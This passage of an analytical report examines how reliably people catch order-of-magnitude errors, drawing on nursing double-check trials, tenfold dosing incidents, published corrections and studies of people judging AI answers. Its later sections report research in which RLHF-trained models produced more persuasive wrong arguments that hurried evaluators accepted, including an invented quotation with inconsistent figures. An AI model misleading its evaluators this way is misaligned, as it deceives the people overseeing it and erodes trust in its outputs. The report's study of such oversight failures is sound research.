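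Doses and engineering figures are often decimals, so a wrong decimal may not look odd. GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, gave a dose of 0.07499 gray when the correct figure was 0.7499. BeNEDect's high detection rates for factors of 0.01 and 0.001 are therefore probably higher than people would achieve on numbers like these.

The result for factors of 100 and 1,000 is more reliable, but it depends on what the numbers measured. One of Sakamoto and colleagues' examples changes 1791, the year Mozart died, to 1791000, which readers can tell is wrong without knowing anything about Mozart. Many of the Wikipedia passages were about history or football. Nearly everybody knows the plausible range for years, dates and football scores, but few people know it for the strength of steel.

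The program also changed the digits of a number, while a model may write the wrong unit or scale word. Multiplying the 750 in "$750 million" by a thousand gives "$750,000 million", which looks odd even to a reader who hasn't considered whether the amount is plausible. The same error written as "$750 billion" looks normal, and BeNEDect does not show whether people would catch it as easily.

The results for swapped numbers support this caution. People found the swaps hard to detect, and a number taken from another headline or tweet tends to look plausible in its new place. Sakamoto and colleagues did not sort the swaps by size, so small changes may explain some of the difficulty. But if people miss wrong numbers because they look ordinary, they are likely to miss 1,800 mg, since many drugs come in doses of that order.

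The main gap in the evidence concerns tenfold errors. In their discussion, Sakamoto and colleagues list them neither among the changes that people caught well nor among those they caught badly. People presumably catch them more often than errors of a factor of 2 and less often than errors of a factor of 100. A precise ranking would need a larger test anyway, because the human sample had only about 300 errors. If 14 factors shared perhaps a third of those, each factor would have come up about seven times.

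### Nurses and wrong doses

Nurses check doses as part of their work, and many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs. Several trials have tested this practice with planted errors. None breaks down its results by the size of the error, but they show how often trained people miss mistakes in a subject they know.

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, March 2026) describes a randomised simulation that compared single checks with independent double-checks, in which two nurses separately verify the drug, the dose and the other details. The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour sessions, each with one pair of nurses. Every pair worked under both conditions, in random order. Over 1,160 drug administrations, the nurses had 640 chances to catch a planted error and caught it in 72.2% of them.

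More than a quarter of the errors therefore got past nurses who were checking drugs under observation. Among nurses who checked alone, those with less than five years in the job caught 73.0% of the errors, and the more experienced ones caught 63.2%. The trial does not establish why, but a developer should not assume that the most senior specialist will be the most careful reader of a dose.

In an earlier simulation, nurses caught a wrong dose far less often than a wrong drug. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) reports on 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses who cared for a simulated adult patient with sepsis. The researchers planted two errors, a vial of the wrong drug and a wrong dose for the patient's weight. Of the pairs assigned to a single check, 54% caught the wrong vial and 9% caught the wrong dose. Of those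 assigned to a double check, 100% caught the wrong vial and 33% caught the wrong dose.

The 9% is two of 22 pairs, and the 33% is seven of 21. With numbers this small, the benefit of the second nurse for the dose error could be due to chance. Koyama, who led a 2020 review of research on double-checking, gives an odds ratio of 5.0 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.90 to 27.74, where 1 would mean no difference. The two groups also gave different drugs, insulin for the double check and the sedative midazolam for the single check, and Koyama points out that nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the hospital's policy.

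The gap between the two kinds of error is more informative. A nurse can catch the wrong vial by comparing the name on the label with the name on the order. PSQH's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* calls this error relatively straightforward and the weight-based one more complex. To catch the wrong dose, a nurse had to calculate the correct one, just as a rater would have to multiply 15 mg/kg by 12 kg to reject 1,800 mg. Koyama reports the detection rates but not how far off the dose was, so the 9% could describe a small error or a tenfold one. It does show that checkers who have all the necessary numbers can still miss an error if they don't do the calculation.

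Outside the laboratory, nurses often skip that calculation. Koyama cites a study in which researchers watched nurses give 2,000 doses at a British children's hospital. The nurses completed 11 of the 15 double-checking steps at least 90% of the time, but double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Checking the calculation is the step most likely to expose a misplaced decimal point, and it takes more work than reading a label.

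Results are similarly uneven in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation in which nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors gave an opioid in a setting full of planted mistakes. Participants handled a median of 6 out of 8 items correctly, and 95% drew up the right volume. But only 55% noticed that the drug was the wrong strength or form, and the right volume of the wrong strength is still the wrong dose. Only 48% had the dose double-checked, and the other parts of the double-check were done even less often.

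Checkers can do much better in a narrower task. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the United States, cites a 2001 study in which Grasha and colleagues put artificial errors into medication carts and sample pharmacy orders. Independent double-checks caught 95% of them, and neither workload nor time on shift made a difference. The participants in the sepsis trial also had a sick patient to look after, which may explain part of the gap between 95% and 9%, but the errors differed too. Still, a rater who must judge an answer's tone, completeness and accuracy is probably more like the sepsis nurses than like someone checking a cart.

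### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Developers can ask several raters to judge the same answer, in the hope that one will notice what another missed. If two people check separately and each catches a share p of the errors, the share that at least one of them catches should be

1 − (1 − p)²

provided that one person's miss makes the other's no more likely. Two checkers who each catch 66.3% would together catch 88.6%. The table sets this benchmark beside the results of the 2026 trial.

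| | Single check | Independent double-check | Benchmark for two checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Pairs of experienced nurses came close to the benchmark. Among early-career nurses, the detection rate was six percentage points lower with a double check than with a single check, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer per set of medications.

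Westbrook attributes the shortfall to social loafing, people's tendency to put less effort into a task they share. The trial tested this by comparing nurses' performance when they checked alone and when they checked first in a pair. The task was the same, except that in a pair someone else would check afterwards. Nurses were about 10% less likely to catch an error when they worked in pairs. The effect was strongest among early-career nurses, whose detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they checked first in a pair.

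Besides loafing, two people can miss the same error because it is hard for both of them to spot. ISMP distinguishes slips that arise within one person, such as a miscalculation, from errors that the surroundings make more likely, such as misreading a confusing label. A colleague will rarely repeat the miscalculation but may well misread the label in the same way. Similarly, raters who don't know the paracetamol dose for a toddler may well miss the same dosing error, and adding more raters who don't know it won't help.

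When checkers talk, one can also argue the other out of a correct suspicion. Patient Safety Solutions' *More Caution on Double Checks* (2020) reports that in the sepsis trial some second nurses dissuaded the first from acting on an error. These second nurses tended to be older and more experienced. Other second nurses rushed their colleague. But nurses in the double-check group who found the weight-based order confusing always raised it with their partner, while those in the single-check group often dismissed their own concerns.

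Double-checks in hospitals are rarely as independent as the 2026 trial required. Westbrook and colleagues earlier watched 298 nurses give more than 5,100 doses in a children's hospital whose policy required independent double-checks for most drugs. Only 1% of the required checks were independent. In 93%, the nurses shared information while checking, which can lead the second nurse to see what the first one expects. The researchers found no link between these double-checks and fewer errors.

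Raters who work separately and never see each other's choices avoid this problem. They might still make less effort if they know that others will judge the same answer, but none of these trials tested raters. The bigger difference is that one nurse's objection can stop a dose in a hospital, whereas two of three raters have to object if a developer takes a majority vote. Suppose that each rater has a 30% chance of noticing the 1,800 mg dose, and that those who miss it vote for the answer because it is warmer. The chance that at least two notice is then about 22%, lower than the 30% chance with one rater.

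### From one marked number to a whole answer

There is a fairly strong case that readers easily catch large errors if they examine the number and know the usual range. People did well on hundredfold and thousandfold errors in BeNEDect, as the perception experiments would predict for anyone comparing a figure with a rough idea of the true one. This applies only if the rater makes that comparison.

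Unlike the participants, who judged a marked number, raters aren't told which number to examine. BeNEDect's Wikipedia passages contain an average of 22.6 numbers. The participants wrongly suspected 7% of the correct numbers they judged, and at that rate a reader who checked every number would wrongly suspect one or two per passage on average. Few people would check every number for long, and raters would more likely skim and stop only at numbers that looked strange. One reason double-checks fail, according to ISMP, is a similar habit of stopping once the first details seem right.

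Errors are also far rarer in good answers than in these trials. Half of BeNEDect's items contained one, and participants in the 2026 simulation saw one in about half the doses. In Nusrat's medical physics test, the best models misplaced a decimal point about once in 700 answers. A rater who judged 700 such answers as accurately as people did in BeNEDect would raise about 49 false alarms and have a 64% chance of catching the one real error. After dozens of groundless objections, a sensible person would object less often and so miss more real errors. Detection might fall least for thousandfold errors, because they leave the least room for doubt.

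A planted-error trial could more closely resemble a rater's work by putting one unmarked wrong dose in a long answer and asking participants which of two answers they prefer. Trials in which doctors review AI drafts have some of these features. BeNEDect and the nursing simulations are better read as estimates of how well people can catch errors when their task is to check numbers or drugs. Raters with less time and more to judge will probably do worse at catching large errors in familiar quantities.

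Even people whose job is to check facts miss some large errors. Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, in a Japanese paper on detecting factual errors in human writing, analysed a newspaper's published corrections and found misplaced digits among the characteristic mistakes. The corrections don't give a detection rate, because they don't show how many such errors the newspaper's staff caught before printing.

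## Records of magnitude errors in practice

Incident reports, published corrections and official inquiries record errors that nobody planted. The people who missed them were doing their ordinary work and had no warning that a figure was wrong, so in this respect they were more like raters than the participants in most trials are. The more detailed records also show who saw the figure, how they interpreted it and how someone found the error.

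### Tenfold doses in children

*Tenfold medication errors* (Doherty and Donnell, 2012) reviewed five years of voluntary incident reports from a children's hospital in Toronto. Of 6,643 medication reports, 252 described a tenfold error, and 22 of those described harm to the patient. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *More 10x Dose Errors in Pediatrics* (2021), 123 of the errors were caught before they reached the child. Pharmacists and nurses caught most of these, and doctors, patients and families caught a few.

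The most common mistakes were miscalculating the dose and programming a pump wrongly. Misplaced decimal points and confusion over zeros were frequent causes. Infusion pumps also contributed, because many have the zero, decimal point and "enter" keys so close together that it is easy to press two at once. Paper orders contributed to some errors, and computerised ordering failed to block almost as many. Staff often overrode the pumps' alerts. More than a third of the errors arose when somebody was giving the drug, too late for a pharmacist to catch them.

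Almost 30% of the errors were underdoses, particularly of drugs for infections. Underdoses can be as serious as overdoses, but staff have less reason to suspect a wrong dose when a child stays ill for lack of an antibiotic than when a child stops breathing after too much morphine. Underdoses may therefore be more common than reported.

Between July 2017 and June 2019, paediatricians and hospital pharmacists across Wales reported 50 doses that were at least ten times too large or too small, according to *Incidence of paediatric 10-fold medication errors in Wales* (Tse and Tuthill, 2020). Seven were underdoses. In 30 cases the child never received the drug. Of the 20 children who did, five suffered temporary harm, and all recovered. Tse and Tuthill put the minimum rate at one error per 3,797 admissions.

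A tenfold error is harder to recognise in a child's dose than in an adult's. Daniel Hawcutt, a specialist in children's medicines, explains in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Fatal mistakes* that doctors know an adult takes 1 g of paracetamol or 400 mg of ibuprofen, but cannot have the same intuitive feel for children's doses. Children's doctors treat both 5 kg newborns and 50 kg adolescents, so at the same dose per kilogram, a tenfold overdose for the newborn is the right dose for the adolescent. The people who caught large errors in BeNEDect could often rely on knowing the usual range, but in children's medicine that range spans about a factor of ten. A developer who hires paediatricians as raters shouldn't assume that they will notice a tenfold error.

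### Five overdoses in one weekend

*Weight-based medication errors in children*, a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a single tenfold error in detail. In March 2020, hospital doctors decided to give Felicity, a four-year-old with a blood clot, 100 units of the blood thinner dalteparin per kilogram twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg, so a junior doctor correctly calculated a dose of 1,520 units and rounded it down to 1,500. In the electronic prescribing system, he selected a ready-filled syringe of 15,000 units, meaning to change the amount, but forgot. Felicity received the full 15,000 units five times.

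| Who saw the dose | Their reaction | Why they let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist pharmacist | Thought it high and looked it up | Misread 15,000 as 1,500 |
| Nurse 2 | Questioned it | Nurse 1 told her that pharmacy had discussed it, and a note mentioned haematology |
| Nurse 4 | Called it very high | Nurse 3 agreed, but pointed to the note |
| Nurse 5 | Called it "whacking" and looked it up | The note, the pharmacist's check, and experience of very ill patients getting unusual doses |
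| Nurses 6 and 7 | Found it outside the recommended range | Doctors, pharmacy and haematology had all seen it |

At least six staff members, including Nurse 3, recognised that the dose was high, but they were reassured by a note that read "as per discussion with haematology". The junior doctor had typed it to record that the specialists had agreed on the treatment, but they had agreed to 100 units per kilogram, not 15,000 units. He told HSIB that he often added such notes because nurses queried doses. By Sunday, a nurse who questioned the dose was told that three groups of experts had approved it, although the pharmacist had misread it and the haematologist had approved a different one.

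The nurse who found the error had taken no part in these checks. On Sunday night, while preparing dalteparin for another patient, she noticed that Felicity's box had a purple banner, which marked an adult dose that the ward did not normally stock. A few hours later Felicity vomited blood. The nurse thought about the box during her break, went back to the prescription, calculated the dose from the standard guide and saw that the prescribed dose was ten times too high. She had checked it because of the box and the vomiting, not because the figure had looked wrong. A scan then showed a new bleed in Felicity's brain.

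The dose looked large, and the staff checked it, but they trusted other people's approval more than their own doubts. Neither of the two views about huge errors fits this case well. A rater might similarly notice a wrong dose in a model's answer but explain it away because the answer attributed it to a clinical guideline. One hospital's case can't show how often raters would do this.

### A multiplication in a scientific paper

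In the autumn of 2024, newspapers around the world warned readers about black plastic spatulas. The warnings came from a peer-reviewed study in the journal Chemosphere, which had found flame retardants in black plastic household goods. The researchers estimated that someone cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms a day of one of these chemicals. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, an amount unlikely to carry any health risk, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60 kg adult they gave the following limit:

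7,000 × 60 = 42,000 nanograms a day

The correct reference dose is 420,000, so the estimated intake was about 8% of it, rather than the 83% the paper had implied. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) corrected the figure and replaced the statement that the intake "would approach" the reference dose with one saying it was an order of magnitude lower.

All the numbers needed to catch the error were on the page, but the three authors, the journal's reviewers and many journalists missed it. *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, acknowledges that reviewers might miss it "with all those zeros floating around". The choice of unit probably made the error harder to notice. Lumley (2025), in *Black spatulas*, points out that 7,000 nanograms is 7 micrograms. In micrograms, the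 faulty sum would have been 7 × 60 = 42, which is much harder to overlook.

Lumley, a professor of biostatistics, made a larger error in the same post. The agency set the reference dose by dividing a dose given to mice by 300, to allow a margin of safety, but Lumley wrote that it had multiplied. A reader found the mistake by working out what the claim would mean in practice, without looking up any toxicology, and asked in the comments why anyone would conclude that 300 grams of something is safe because 1 gram is. Lumley corrected the verb, but a later sentence still puts the reference dose at 300 times the highest dose tested on the mice, when it is a 300th of that dose. The stated value is therefore 90,000 times too high.

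Joe Schwarcz, the chemist at McGill University in Canada who publicised the spatula error, had heard from many people who wanted to know whether to throw their utensils away. In the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?*, he explains that calling a chemical "harmful" raises the question of how actual exposure compares with harmful doses. His answer depended on how exposure compared with the reference dose, so he had a reason to look closely at the calculation. According to RNZ (2024), the study had appeared online in September, and Schwarcz wrote about the error in early December.

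Schwarcz was not the only one to notice, as WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?* mentions. But even a sceptical expert could miss it. Gideon Meyerowitz-Katz, an epidemiologist, read the research closely and wrote an article for Slate in November on why he was keeping his spatula. He objected that the exposure estimate relied on 15 minutes in hot oil, which is not how people cook. Slate added a note about the arithmetic only in December, after Schwarcz's article. Someone who is looking for weak methods may not repeat a multiplication, and a rater who is judging whether an answer is helpful and well argued may not either. (The case later inspired AI tools that search papers for errors.)

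After learning of the error, Liu and colleagues wrote that it did not affect the paper's overall conclusion. They had a point, since the study was designed to find out which products contained flame retardants, and the multiplication did not affect that. But the comparison was the most useful number in the paper for a reader deciding whether to keep a spatula.

The intake estimate was also wrong. A second correction, *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2025), reduced it from 34,700 to 7,900 nanograms a day, or about 2% of the reference dose. The researchers had misinterpreted another team's formula. To find this 4.4-fold error, a reader would have had to know the formula and which utensils to include. The researchers corrected the multiplication error within weeks of Schwarcz's article, but they did not correct this one until 2025.

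### Budgets and a spacecraft

In 2025 Pakistan's Auditor General published a report of irregularities worth 375 trillion rupees in the federal accounts. That was more than 27 times the country's annual budget, as Abbasi (2025) noted in *AGP's U-turn*. Dawn's *New AGP to face fallout from most expensive typo* describes disbelief even within the government, but the auditor general repeatedly defended the report. After sustained criticism, his department admitted that it had printed "trillion" instead of "billion" in two places. The corrected total was 9.769 trillion rupees, so the original was too high by a factor of about 38, or 1.6 orders of magnitude. Each wrong word multiplied an amount by a thousand, but the total grew by a smaller factor, presumably because most of the corrected total came from amounts that had been printed correctly.

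This case supports the view that huge errors are easy to see, at least for readers who have something to compare them with. Anyone who knew the size of the budget could tell that the total was absurd. The auditors published the total even though they surely knew the size of the budget.

A US case involved the same one-letter error as the $750 billion programme. Fortune (2026) reports that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative first led by Elon Musk, began posting a list of its savings in February 2025. The list valued one cancelled contract at $8 billion when it was worth $8 million. The Daily Beast's *DOGE’s Shocking $8 Billion Mistake Called Out* credits The New York Times with spotting the error. The newspaper suggested that DOGE might have copied it from a federal database, where earlier entries for the contract had also put it at $8 billion. The payments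 showed that this figure was implausible. The contract had cost $2.5 million in its first two and a half years, and at that pace it would have taken 8,000 years to spend $8 billion.

The best-known engineering case involved an error of less than a factor of ten. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999 because one piece of ground software reported the force of small thruster firings in pound-force seconds, while another treated the figures as newton-seconds. One pound-force second is about 4.45 newton-seconds, so the navigators' calculations understated the effect of each firing by that factor, an error of −0.65 on the logarithmic scale. As a result, the spacecraft reached Mars far too low. NASA's investigators found that the navigators had noticed discrepancies during the flight but had pursued them by informal email, and nobody resolved them. As with Felicity's dose, people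 noticed a problem well before the harm was done.

### What the records leave out

An error enters these records only if somebody notices it. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a study by Appelbaum and colleagues, who filmed doctors and nurses in simulated emergencies with children. The clinicians later identified two of their 52 medication errors. These were errors of all kinds, made under pressure, so the proportion may not apply to tenfold errors on a quiet ward. Still, the 252 errors recorded in Toronto exclude any that nobody noticed, and there may have been many.

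For the same reason, the share of errors that people intercepted (49% in Toronto and 60% in Wales) is not a detection rate like those from trials with planted errors. The records omit errors that reached a child without anyone noticing, which inflates the share. But a pharmacist who phones the ward and gets a dose changed may not file a report, which would lower it. The records don't show which effect is larger.

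Voluntary reports also don't give a reliable error rate, because the number of reports depends on how willing staff are to make them. Doherty and Donnell's figures imply about one reported tenfold error per 1,600 patient-days in hospital. *Incidence and nature of dosing errors in paediatric medications*, a systematic review, found that rates from voluntary reports ranged from 0.03 dosing errors per 100 admissions in the UK to 2 per 100 in the United States, a 67-fold difference that is unlikely to reflect how many errors hospitals actually made. The Welsh study, which asked for reports every month, found 0.026 tenfold errors per 100 admissions, almost as high as the UK rate of 0.03 for dosing errors of every size.

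The public cases are even less representative. Journalists wrote about the spatulas, the 375 trillion rupees and the $8 billion contract because the mistakes were striking. A misplaced decimal point in an obscure paper would probably have gone unreported, so these cases can't show whether people miss thousandfold errors more or less often than tenfold ones. They show that several trained people in a row can miss errors of either size.

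These cases also show that detection can depend heavily on someone checking the figure again. The nurse found Felicity's overdose on the third night, and Schwarcz wrote about the spatulas more than two months after the study appeared. Both figures were still available when someone had a new reason to examine them. By contrast, a rater's choice usually goes into the training data with any error in the answer unmarked, and few people will read that answer again.

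## Studies of people judging model answers

The nurses, reviewers and auditors in these records were checking other people's work, and people may trust a model's answer more or less than a colleague's. No published study appears to have tested raters directly by planting tenfold and thousandfold errors in model answers, showing each one beside a correct answer, and counting the votes. The closest match is the dataset in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026), which contains 1,500 sentences adapted from scientific papers and has scale errors as one of five classes. However, the dataset tests software, and people spot-checked only 50 items.

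Models make order-of-magnitude errors in material that a rater might see. In *Show Your Work* (2026), small open-weight models answered questions about companies' financial filings, and errors of scale or unit made up 57% of their confident wrong answers in the basic set-up. Making the models quote the filing word for word exposed many errors, but most of the wrong answers that passed this check came from the correct line. A rater who checked the quotation against the filing would find the right digits, and would have to read the column heading or the note on units to see that the amount was wrong.

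The available studies measure how often people accept answers with errors of any kind, so they are only indirect evidence about magnitude errors. They do help to separate the effects of the rater's time and expertise, the tone of the answer, and whether there is a correct value to compare it with.

### Doctors reviewing drafted replies

In a simulation published in npj Digital Medicine in 2025, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-drafted reply that the doctors could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 doctors missed the problem in any given one of the four, and the average doctor missed about two thirds of them. Only one doctor dealt with all four.

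The doctors had 80 chances in total to catch an error and missed about 53. At least 13 doctors missed the error in each of the four drafts, which makes a minimum of 52 misses. The misses were therefore spread almost evenly over the drafts, and one unusually hard draft can't explain the result.

Nurses in the 2026 double-checking simulation caught 72.2% of the planted errors, a much larger share than the doctors caught. The nurses' task was to check drugs, whereas the doctors were answering messages and had to notice an error along the way, much as a rater does. That difference may explain much of the gap, though the errors also differed. In a survey, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

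PcMED Project describes the errors as factual errors or harmful omissions and mentions no wrong figure, so the trial can't be counted as evidence about doses. Omissions may be especially hard to catch. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical record-keeping, points out that the reader has to notice that something is missing. A dose of 1,800 mg is visible in the text, so the same doctors might have done better at catching it.

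Human checking can also work well. The same review cites a study in which it reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The checker can presumably compare a note with the recording or their own memory of the consultation, whereas a rater reading a model's answer about steel has no original to compare it with.

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals in New York City and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. This may mean that doctors are choosier at work than in a simulation. But the system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so doctors did not necessarily read and reject the drafts they didn't use.

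### Crowdworkers and confident answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) directly compared crowdworkers with more careful readers in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They recruited native English speakers through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. One group marked model answers for several kinds of error, including factual errors, and another gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and replies to "how to" questions, from models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B.

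The researchers varied the tone by adding a hidden instruction to some requests. In one version, they told the model to respond authoritatively and persuasively, as if it knew the subject well, and in another, they told it to be cautious and uncertain. They then marked about 300 of the answers themselves to estimate how many errors there really were.

| Tone of the answers | Factual errors marked by crowdworkers | Factual errors marked by the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate ÷ researchers' rate |
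|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

(Percentages are shares of answers, leaving out those in which the model refused to respond.)

The last column is a rough upper limit on the share of errors the crowdworkers caught, because some of their marks were probably false alarms. At best, they caught about one in five of the factual errors in ordinary answers and one in eleven in assertive answers. They reported half as many errors in assertive answers as in ordinary ones, although the researchers found at least as many in the assertive answers.

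The exact percentages are uncertain. The researchers' 300 answers covered five styles, so each had about 60, and the 12.5% for cautious answers represents only about six answers with errors. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own marks are not strictly unbiased. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so tone was not the only difference. But the crowdworkers' marks covered 1,500 answers, and the link with tone also held when the researchers grouped answers by how assertive people had found them, regardless of the instruction the model had received.

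Technical language had much less effect. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.4% of answers written in complex, expert language and in 5.1% of those written as if for a child. This suggests that a confident tone probably does more than medical wording to make a rater trust an instruction like "Give 1,800 mg".

Assertiveness also correlated strongly with perceived quality (0.68), though Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether assertiveness made people rate answers higher or good answers seemed more assertive. They also found that Llama 2, which its developer had trained with RLHF, was more assertive than other models at the same level of perceived quality. They call this finding preliminary because the models differed in other ways. If it holds up, raters reward assertive answers, which are also the ones in which they are worst at finding errors.

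### What a factual error costs an answer

A rater who notices an error may still take few points off for it. Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score, using 900 answers whose tone they had not altered. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but by much less.

The low penalty for factual errors could mean that people notice them and give them little weight, or that people miss them because they aren't paying attention or don't know enough. The estimate also relied on crowdworkers to identify which answers contained factual errors. If they missed as many as in the tone experiment, most answers with factual errors were counted as error-free, and the estimate would understate the penalty.

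To check whether people were paying attention, the researchers also included answers to different requests. Crowdworkers scored these irrelevant answers lower more than 97% of the time, so they were clearly reading. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors, although relevance doesn't affect whether a statement is true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's first impression of an answer affects how they judge each detail. If good impressions have the same effect, a clear and well-organised explanation of why steel yields would make a reader less likely to suspect "250 kPa".

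### Judging against the clock

The researchers told the crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, so they could find correct values, but they had too little time to verify many figures. Marking errors in a pair of answers paid £0.60, and the median pay was more than £13 an hour. The typical crowdworker therefore spent less than three minutes reading a request and two answers and checking each answer for several kinds of error. Overall scores paid half as much, which implies less than a minute and a half per pair.

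Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) set time limits for judging answers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They hired 35 people on the freelancing site Upwork, most of whom described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each question came with a long passage, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and participants had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. In a separate task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases.

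Participants judged outputs from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct. For the questions, Wen and colleagues used two versions of RLHF, one with a reward model trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other with one trained on chatbot users' general preferences.

| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in percentage points |
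|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

The figures for the model before RLHF are as relevant to raters as the increases that made the study well known. Before RLHF, people already accepted more than two in five of the wrong arguments. Counting correct arguments as well, they misjudged 42.9% of the outputs in one version of the question task and 40.8% in the other, when guessing would have got 50% wrong. After RLHF with the task-specific reward model, they misjudged 58.5%, which is worse than guessing. They were not careless, since they used the full three minutes and earned twice as much for a right judgement as for a wrong one.

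The time limit probably explains much of this, because the correct answers came from people who had read the same passages without one. But Wen and colleagues did not vary the limit, so their results don't show how much a rater would gain from ten minutes instead of three. Extra time would also help raters much more when they have a passage to read than when they are judging a dose they can't look up.

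One of their examples contains a magnitude error. A model defending the wrong answer to a question about open-access journals invented a quotation claiming that open-access publishing would raise Australia's gross domestic product (GDP) by $25.8 million a year, or 0.03%. Those figures imply a GDP of $86 billion, but Australia's GDP in 2008, the year in the quotation, was about a trillion dollars, more than ten times as much. The participant commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct." This is a single case, and the size of Australia's economy had little to do with the question, but the participant evidently treated the numbers as a reason to believe the answer without checking whether they were consistent.

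### The dispute over the RLHF result

Wen and colleagues presented the rise in accepted errors as an unintended result of standard RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had planned to build on that work, but found what they consider major bugs in its code (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, 2026).

During training on the question task, the program cut off each passage after a few hundred tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the shortened passages with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, without any of the passage. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could earn a higher score only by sounding right. When Chandna and colleagues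 ran the original code themselves, the language model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then corrected one of the three experiments, the question task with the general reward model. They switched to a newer model that could take in longer texts, gave the full passage to both the language model and the reward model, and had the language model reason before it answered. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In their run of the original set-up, the reward model's scores had risen while accuracy slipped.

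Using the shortened passages again with the newer model gave a result in between. The model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its scores rose. The original finding therefore seems to depend on more than the missing text, which Chandna and colleagues take as further evidence that it is fragile. They did not correct the other two experiments. In the programming task, the experiment's code cut off the text of roughly a third of the problems and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code.

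Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators can't check long texts. That is true of many raters, but the published paper doesn't give this explanation. Few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it can't answer, so the rise of 24.1 points should not be used as an estimate of what ordinary RLHF does to a model.

The measurements of people still stand. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, and nothing they found suggests that Wen's participants judged the outputs differently from what the paper reports. A faulty training process had produced more persuasive wrong arguments, and people with three minutes accepted more of them. The reason the arguments had become persuasive matters little to the question of whether raters catch errors. Chandna and colleagues also consider it clearly true that training on human feedback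 gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they note that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

The study tested reading comprehension and programming, and did not examine wrong figures separately. It shows that hurried readers accept false conclusions when they are well argued, so they would probably treat a budget figure in a persuasive paragraph the same way. But it doesn't show whether seeing $750 billion would make them pause to question it.

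### Something to compare the answer with

People judge answers best when they can check them without outside help. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Nature, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues asked participants, mostly non-experts, to say whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or an evasion, or whether they were unsure. The tasks were additions, anagrams, geography questions, science questions, and practical jobs such as rearranging a timetable.

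Participants reliably caught wrong answers only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. A reader can check these answers without outside information, by redoing a short sum or comparing the letters of an anagram with those of the proposed word. One of the geography questions asks for the largest city less than 98 km from Altea, a town in Spain, and a reader without a map and a list of populations can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

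A rater can check a dose with its multiplication written out, much like an easy addition. A bare "250 kPa" for the strength of steel is more like the question about Altea, because a rater who has no idea what the strength should be can't tell that the figure is a thousand times too small.

Zhou and colleagues found that people recognised which questions were hard but did not reject more of the answers to them. Early models often avoided questions they could not answer or produced something that was plainly not an answer, while those trained to follow instructions tended to give a plausible wrong answer instead. The models in the study date from 2023 or earlier, and current models get many more of these questions right. The findings about readers should hold for longer, though a reader who has seen a model succeed a hundred times may well check it less.

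*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. It also reports that showing the reasons for a recommendation doesn't consistently help, and sometimes makes people trust a wrong one more. A model that explains at length the dose it recommends may therefore seem more credible without giving the reader a way to check the dose.

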